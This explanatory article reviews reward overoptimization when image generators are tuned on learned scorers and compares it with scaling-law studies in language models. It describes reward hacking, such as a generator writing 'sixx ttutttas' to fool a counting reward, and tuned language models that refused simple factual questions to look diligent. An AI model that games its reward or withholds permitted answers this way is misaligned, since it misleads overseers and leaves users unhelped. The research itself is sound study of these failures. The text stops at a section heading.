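# Reward overoptimization in image generation compared with the text scaling results

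## What does it mean to tune an image generator on a learned score?

Reward overoptimization occurs when training pushes a model too far towards an imperfect measure of quality, so the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers have studied it most closely in language models, where the score from a more accurate judge first rises and then falls as tuning moves the model away from its starting point. Text-to-image generators now undergo the same kind of tuning.

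After its main training, an image generator imitates its training pictures, which were mostly taken from the web with little selection. Users want a narrower range of pictures. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual complaints: wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that most people dislike. Developers therefore add a stage in which a program scores each picture and the generator is trained to produce pictures that score higher. The score often comes from another neural network trained on human choices, because a single run can need tens of thousands of ratings and people are too slow and expensive to supply them.

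### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During its main training, developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at every level. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise, $x_T$. The network estimates which part of it is noise, guided by the prompt. The sampler then removes some of that part and usually adds a little fresh randomness, producing $x_{T-1}$. The process repeats on each result until, after $T$ rounds, it produces the finished picture, $x_0$. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used 50 rounds with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that denoises a compressed version of the image and expands it into pixels at the end.

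Each round amounts to a draw from a bell curve:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the centre of the curve (the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner image), and $\sigma_t$ sets how much randomness the sampler adds.

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use flow matching instead. Training blends a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$, the direction in which the blend moves as $t$ grows. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in a few dozen steps. The standard sampler adds no randomness after the initial draw, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, which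 is convenient for users but complicates reinforcement learning.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Black and colleagues treated image generation as a problem of this kind, and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently did the same at the same time. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The denoising network is the policy, the rule that picks actions. Every step earns zero reward except the last, when the scorer rates the finished image.

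It would seem simpler to treat the whole picture as one action and make high-scoring pictures more probable. But that requires the probability of a finished picture, and to get it one would have to add up every path through the noise that ends there, which nobody can do exactly. The probability of a single step, by contrast, comes straight from the bell curve. The chain of small decisions replaces one impossible calculation with many easy ones, and gives this rule for changing the weights:

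$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward and $r(x_0,c)$ is the score of the finished picture. Training generates a picture, scores it, and then makes every step that led to it more likely, in proportion to the score. Black and colleagues first subtract the running average score for that prompt and divide by the spread, so the steps that led to a below-average picture become less likely. The same number is used for all 50 steps, so the formula doesn't distinguish the step that settled how many wolves the picture would contain from the step that sharpened their fur.

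### Three ways to apply pressure

Methods that use this rule are called policy-gradient training. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), from Black and colleagues, repeatedly generates 256 images, scores them and adjusts the weights by small, capped amounts. DPOK, from Fan and colleagues, tunes on the ImageReward scorer and also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to flow matching. The standard flow sampler is deterministic, so it offers no alternative actions to compare. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at each step and corrects the velocity to keep the distribution of images at every stage unchanged. It then generates 24 images for a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. Too little noise slowed learning, while with far too much the images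 fell apart and received zero reward.

Policy gradients are attractive because the scorer can be a black box. Training needs only its score, whether the scorer is a neural network, an object counter or a measure of file size.

When the scorer is itself a neural network, the generator can be tuned faster with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. It calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the score and carries that information back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. DRaFT, the version in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), raised one common aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Because going back through all 50 steps can make the gradients explode, DRaFT goes back through only the last few steps, or only the very last. AlignProp, from *Aligning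 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), stops the backward pass at a random point, because the full pass led the model to collapse. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, halts generation at a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, predicts the finished picture from there and scores the prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether to train through the last step alone. Xu and colleagues report that this was very unstable and gave bad results, while Clark and colleagues found that it made the most efficient use of computing power. Both groups agree that these methods optimize the score strongly. In the DRaFT experiments on aesthetic score, pictures improved at first and then converged on very similar high-scoring images. This failure is known as diversity collapse, in which different random seeds give nearly the same picture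 for a prompt. Clark and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a fast method also finds a scorer's flaws quickly, which is a step towards fixing them.

Best-of-n involves no training. The generator makes n pictures for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and only the highest-rated one is kept. Xu and colleagues picked the best of 64 this way. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, varied both the starting noise and the wording around the prompt, kept the picture that their own scorer rated highest, and found that human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The computation grows with n and has to be repeated for every prompt. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, point out that selection works well only if the original model already produces high-scoring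 samples reasonably often. Training has the advantage that it can produce pictures the original model would almost never make, but this also leads it to kinds of pictures on which nobody has checked the scorer.

### What the scorers are made of

Most learned scorers start from a network that already relates pictures to words, which developers then train further on human judgments. The best known of these networks is CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists. The table gives the figures for four scorers that appear often in the literature. Those for HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) come from *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024).

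| Scorer | Built on | Human judgments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP, with a linear model on top | 176,000 ratings of images |
| PickScore | CLIP-H, a version of CLIP | 583,747 choices between two images, by 4,375 users of a web app |
| HPSv2 | A vision-language model | 798,090 choices, derived from rankings by 57 paid annotators |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another network that links images and text | 136,892 comparisons, by annotators from a data-labelling company |

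The LAION predictor differs from the others in two ways. It ignores the prompt, so it does not penalize an attractive picture of the wrong animal. It was also trained on ratings from 1 to 10, and the highest ratings went mostly to artworks. When Black and colleagues tuned a generator on it, naturalistic animal pictures turned into artistic drawings.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are preference scorers, trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Training sets the scores so that the gap between two pictures' scores predicts which one a person would choose. With ImageReward's formula, a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring picture. A single score, such as 1.2, has no fixed meaning on its own because training constrains only the gaps.

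On held-out human choices, PickScore was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (ties earn half points, which lifts the random figure above 50%). Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but note that the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the research team, did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. ImageReward agreed with its annotators on 65.1% of test comparisons, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. These are respectable results for a matter of taste, but the scorers still disagree with people on many pairs, and tuning can push images towards what the scorer prefers in those cases. Some of the scorers' leanings are already known. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours a prettier image than the one CLIP-H picks, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt,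 and Clark and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic.

A single score also averages over people who disagree. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the choices PickScore was trained on to fit personalized rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded comparisons.

UnifiedReward is a more recent learned scorer, built to assess both image understanding and image generation. Flow-GRPO uses it as a judge in its experiments, alongside ImageReward and the LAION predictor.

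Other rewards follow fixed rules. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, using software that detects the objects and compares them with the prompt. For counting, Flow-GRPO turns the result into a reward of $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. A picture with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The reward for text rendering similarly falls with the number of single-character edits needed to turn the lettering in the picture into the requested text, so a ten-letter sign with two wrong letters scores 0.8. These rules are harder to dispute than a learned score, but they are narrow, so a blurred, ugly picture still gets full marks if the software detects all four giraffes.

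### When the score and the aim come apart

The score that training raises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. Raising it by exploiting its flaws is called reward hacking. Black and colleagues published two early examples in 2023.

One experiment fixed the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded the generator for images that JPEG compresses badly, that is, for large files. Detailed pictures make large files, so early in training the reward favoured sharp edges and fine texture. Random speckle makes even larger files, and with further training the pictures lost all recognisable content and became high-frequency noise.

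The other concerned counting. The prompts asked for a given number of animals, and the reward came from LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. A separate program compared LLaVA's description with the prompt and gave a higher reward for a closer match. LLaVA has a known tendency to treat writing in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. The generator tuned with DDPO began to exploit this by writing the number into the image instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

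The two failures have different causes. The file-size failure came from treating size as a goal, since the measurement itself stayed accurate. In the turtle case, the goal was sensible but the measurement was wrong. Learned preference scorers can fail in both ways, because they have systematic biases and can also inaccurately score pictures unlike any in their training data.

Noise and misspelt text are easy to see in an image. Detecting subtler damage requires a second score, the gold reward, which experimenters treat as the truth when they judge the tuned model. In the text studies, a large reward model provides this score. For images, it usually comes from another scorer or human raters. Overoptimization, in the strict sense, means that the gold reward falls as the proxy reward continues to rise.

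It also takes a measure of how far tuning has gone. Training steps will not do, because a step of DRaFT and a step of DDPO are not comparable. The text studies measure drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before tuning, and their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

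Suppose that, for the prompt "a cat", the reference model produces a photograph half the time and a drawing half the time, while the tuned model produces drawings 90% of the time. If we count only these two outcomes, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the tuned model always produced drawings, the divergence would be 0.69 nats. If it always produced something that the reference model produces once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be 6.9 nats. KL divergence therefore measures how unusual the tuned model's outputs would be for the reference model, but not whether they are better. Real images have too many possible outcomes to sum over, so experimenters have to use substitutes.

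Training can also include a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward $r$, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more. According to Uehara and colleagues, such training would ideally multiply each picture's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. If drawings of cats score one point more than photographs and $\beta$ is 0.5, the reference model's even split becomes 88% drawings. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it becomes 98%. The penalty limits how much a flaw in the scorer can change the model, but it limits real improvements in the same way.

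The comparison with text rests on an experiment in which researchers tune a generator on scorer A and save copies during training. For each copy, they generate images from a fixed set of prompts, average the ratings from scorer B, which was not used in training, and measure the copy's drift from the reference model. Plotting B's average rating against drift shows whether the rating rises and then falls, as it does for text, and if so, at what amount of drift it starts to fall.

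## What did the text experiments measure?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gold reward of a language model rises and falls during tuning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took the gold reward from a large reward model. Using human raters would have been very expensive, because successive versions of a model differ only slightly and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

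### A model in place of the raters

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, set 10% aside for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy learned the gold model's preferences from a limited set of examples, just as an ordinary reward model learns people's preferences.

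They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. In their tests, adding one had much the same effect as stopping early. Afterwards they shifted all the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

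One of the sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward dropped to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had the highest gold reward of all, 0.55. The gold reward for a single question varies erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

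Using a model as the judge makes the experiment affordable but probably makes the proxies look more reliable than they are. The proxies share an architecture with the gold model and learn from its labels, whereas people may disagree with both. Gao and colleagues add in the 2023 conference version that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The design also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

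### Measuring the distance

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank all the answers that the reference model might give by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a particular answer. For a single random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers, $u$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between the two is

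$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Selection therefore needs a very large number of samples to move the output even a moderate distance from the reference model.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If some do, it gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the true divergence levels off at ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) as n grows. A model with only two equally likely answers would behave this way, like the generator that went from an even split of photographs and drawings to drawings alone. The gap between the bound and the true divergence matters mainly when answers are short enough to repeat.

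PPO has no such formula, but a language model assigns an exact probability to any finished answer. Experimenters can therefore sample answers from the tuned model and average the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes, moving a model twice as far in the same direction roughly quadruples the divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

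$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference model. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward improves with distance, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The formulas came from trial and error, not theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$ fixes this but made the fitted curve extrapolate substantially worse. A power law needed a third coefficient, and its best fits were close to the logarithm.

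Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, which is zero when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
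| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this expression is the peak's position.)

As an illustration, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n (values not taken from the paper), the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5. That is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 10 already achieves a gain of 0.72, and the best of 100 achieves 0.94. At n = 60,000 the gain has fallen only to 0.93, and it does not reach zero until n is roughly 200 billion.

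For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.56 and β = 0.2, again as an illustration. The peak is at d = 6.05, or 36.6 nats, with a gain of 1.21. Its position is much more sensitive to the coefficients than in the best-of-n example, because β appears in an exponent. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move from 36.6 to 68.2 nats. The same reduction in the best-of-n example would move the peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats.

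The two curves also fall at different speeds after the peak. At twice the peak's distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, whatever the coefficients, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its best gain. The same relative overshoot therefore loses a smaller share of the gain with reinforcement learning, although a training run can overshoot much further than a sampling budget usually allows.

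Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula's prediction held. This 60-fold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. They also fitted both formulas to the early part of the curves and checked them against the later part, but for reinforcement learning they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. The proxy rewards were harder to predict than the gold rewards, because although they rose roughly in proportion to d at large distances, a straight line did not extrapolate well.

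### What shifted the peak

A larger proxy reward model raised the gold reward at the peak. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. A smaller β makes the peak in the formula later and higher. A developer could therefore use small reward models to estimate how far it is safe to optimize against a larger one.

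More training comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for their effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and this threshold was not noticeably lower for larger proxies. The additional comparisons had to be new ones, since training four times on the same set left the gold reward unchanged, while a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of how they had reached that error, but their results support this only weakly.

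The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards, even though a more capable model might find the proxy's flaws sooner and so peak at a lower KL divergence. The larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less from tuning. The pattern was similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, but two sizes of language model are too few to establish a trend.

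Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of training a fresh proxy from time to time. Suppose that tuning covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and that every stage follows the same curve. The total gain is then

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

The extra term, $\beta d\ln k$, is the benefit of the fresh proxies. In the illustrative example, four stages over a distance of 6.05 would add about 1.7 to the gain of 1.2. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages are very short.

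### Why reinforcement learning moves further

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n before the gold reward peaked. One reason is that best-of-n is already close to optimal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares best-of-n with the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, which here means how often the proxy ranks the selected answer above an ordinary one. The best of n samples wins with probability n/(n+1), so nine samples are enough to win 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. No method can improve on best-of-n's win rate by as much as one percentage point at the same divergence.

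PPO changes the model itself, and each update starts from the previous version. If the updates keep moving the model in roughly the same direction, d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues saw approximately this quadratic growth. With best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

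Some of PPO's KL divergence may come from changes unrelated to reward, such as a habit of phrasing that affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, these changes no longer affected the horizontal axis, and the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

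KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints from one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how much different methods have optimized. If a best-of-n curve peaks at 6 nats and a PPO curve peaks at 37, the two methods may still have exploited the same proxy to a similar degree.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

The simplest explanation for overoptimization is that the proxy is noisy, so the answers with the highest scores owe them partly to luck. Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary noise would not be enough. Let the proxy reward be $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both follow bell curves with mean zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

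$$\mathbb E[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. An answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 3 points better than average. More noise lowers this fraction (here 3/4), but never to zero. Stronger selection would therefore keep raising gold reward, though by less than the proxy score.

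The measured curves did fall, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main one is that optimization moves the answers away from the examples the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length, and tuning may then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to errors of this kind. Noise mainly affects the $\alpha$ term, by making the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start.

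The argument depends on the kind of noise in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies independent errors whose distribution may have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. With heavy tails, an extremely high score is most likely due to a single huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. As the threshold for accepting answers rises, the expected quality of the accepted answers eventually returns to the ordinary average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the true reward can keep growing as the KL penalty is relaxed.

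Noise can therefore undo the gains in principle, but the available measurements make this explanation unlikely. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 text samples from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found an approximately normal distribution, which has light tails. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random text. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the systematic mistakes that Gao and colleagues blame could still be the cause.

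### Tuning without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and tune a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method, DPO (direct preference optimization), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the reference model. The language model then serves as its own reward model. An answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model.

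Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids overoptimization. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 provided the gold reward by comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, many models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

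The logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fit these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. These experiments therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show that the logarithmic formula is the right one.

Model size had a strong effect this time. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model held up better and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak effect in the earlier experiments. When the language model also serves as the reward model, a larger language model is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were already known to resist overoptimization better.

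The decline also shows that overoptimization can happen without a separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the preference data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset records one person preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. A model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated, satisfies DPO's training objective just as well as one that splits its answers evenly between the first two. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to unrated ones without penalty.

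### How much optimization the data can support

The missing rule for data came in September 2026 from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If a proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons and the tuned model may move at most $K$ nats from the reference model, their law states that the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

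The law describes a search for the best item in a random sample. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers will be about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, so each further improvement requires multiplying the number of candidates. A budget of K nats allows roughly the same selection as choosing among $e^K$ answers, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit follows from a standard inequality, which shows that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive t. The bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

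The comparisons impose a second limit. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model it reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt, the tuned model is choosing the best of about 2pM known candidates, however far it may move. Together the two limits give

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

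Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of the same order, even if the preference labels are noisy. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget in step with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization without further benefit. The returns on data diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

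To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model scored them in 300,000 pairs. The researchers saved copies of each proxy as it was trained on these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used every copy for best-of-n selection, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They recorded only each copy's highest average gold reward across all values of n.

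For the smallest proxy, $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a formula using $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one using M. But a formula using plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the proposed law. The test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, plain $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better. The slow, logarithmic growth is well established, but the evidence for the square root is weaker.

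Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by giving higher-scoring answers more weight. They did not train a language model by reinforcement learning or collect human preferences.

The law describes the maximum gold reward and does not predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues show complete best-of-n curves for four amounts of data, but their fits use only the highest points. They do not discuss whether the curves decline or flatten after the peak. If a curve was still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak is just the last measurement.

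The theory implies that the expected gold reward can reach a ceiling under optimization but cannot fall, because the proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. An answer about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score. Real reward models are neural networks that extrapolate, and they can give very high scores to unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to this type of error, which the theory leaves out. Both results can hold if the amount of data limits the height of the peak and extrapolation errors determine what happens beyond it.

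### Decline or plateau

Text experiments from 2026 have produced both outcomes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy written checklists for medical answers, with a small language model as the proxy judge and a stronger one from another company as the gold judge. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. They note that a constant bias in either judge could widen the gap between the scores but could not make one rise while the other falls. They plotted the scores against training steps rather than KL divergence, so we can't compare the positions of these peaks with the earlier ones.

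In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of matched accuracy and averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models to get the gold reward. The proxy reward kept rising over 600 training steps, but the gold reward levelled off. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not supported by the gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty in their runs, which limited how far the models could drift.

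Errors in the proxy affect the shape of the curve only if they favour particular kinds of answer. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-n selection never lowers the expected true reward.

A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its gold score stays flat. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent. Tuning against it raised the share of simple factual questions left unanswered from 10% to 67% in one model and from 21% to 98% in the other. The tuned models typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

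## Can distance from the starting model be measured the same way for images?

The text studies plot gold reward against KL divergence, which they can estimate because a language model gives the exact probability of any answer it writes. An image generator doesn't give the probability of a finished picture, so papers on image tuning either measure the divergence between whole denoising sequences, known as the path KL, or plot something other than KL divergence.

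A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the finished answer contains every token, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the answer. A diffusion model also works in steps, but it discards its intermediate images, so a picture's probability is a sum over every sequence of images that could have produced it. Fan and colleagues point out that it is therefore natural to compare whole sequences for text, whereas for images only the final picture matters.

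A deterministic flow sampler avoids the sum over sequences because only one starting noise leads to each picture. The picture's probability then depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. An exact calculation needs one derivative per step for every number in the compressed image, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses 65,536 numbers for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Random estimates need less computation, but Liu and colleagues still cite the computation required as one reason their method, Flow-GRPO, adds noise to the sampler.

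### Adding up the steps

The path KL is much easier to calculate. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probability of each step. The tuned model and the reference model draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so that part cancels when one divides one probability by the other. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

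$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over sequences generated by the tuned model.

Each step is a draw from a bell curve, and the two models' curves have the same spread $\sigma_t$ but different centres. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, work out the divergence between them. For a particular draw $x$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

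$$\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

If the image has $D$ numbers, the tuned model's draws have an average squared distance of $D\sigma_t^2$ from their own centre. Their average squared distance from the reference model's centre is larger by exactly $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. The $D\sigma_t^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

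A step whose centre has moved by one standard deviation therefore adds half a nat to the total distance. Experimenters estimate the total by running both networks on the same noisy images and comparing their predictions.

### Why the path KL is only an upper bound

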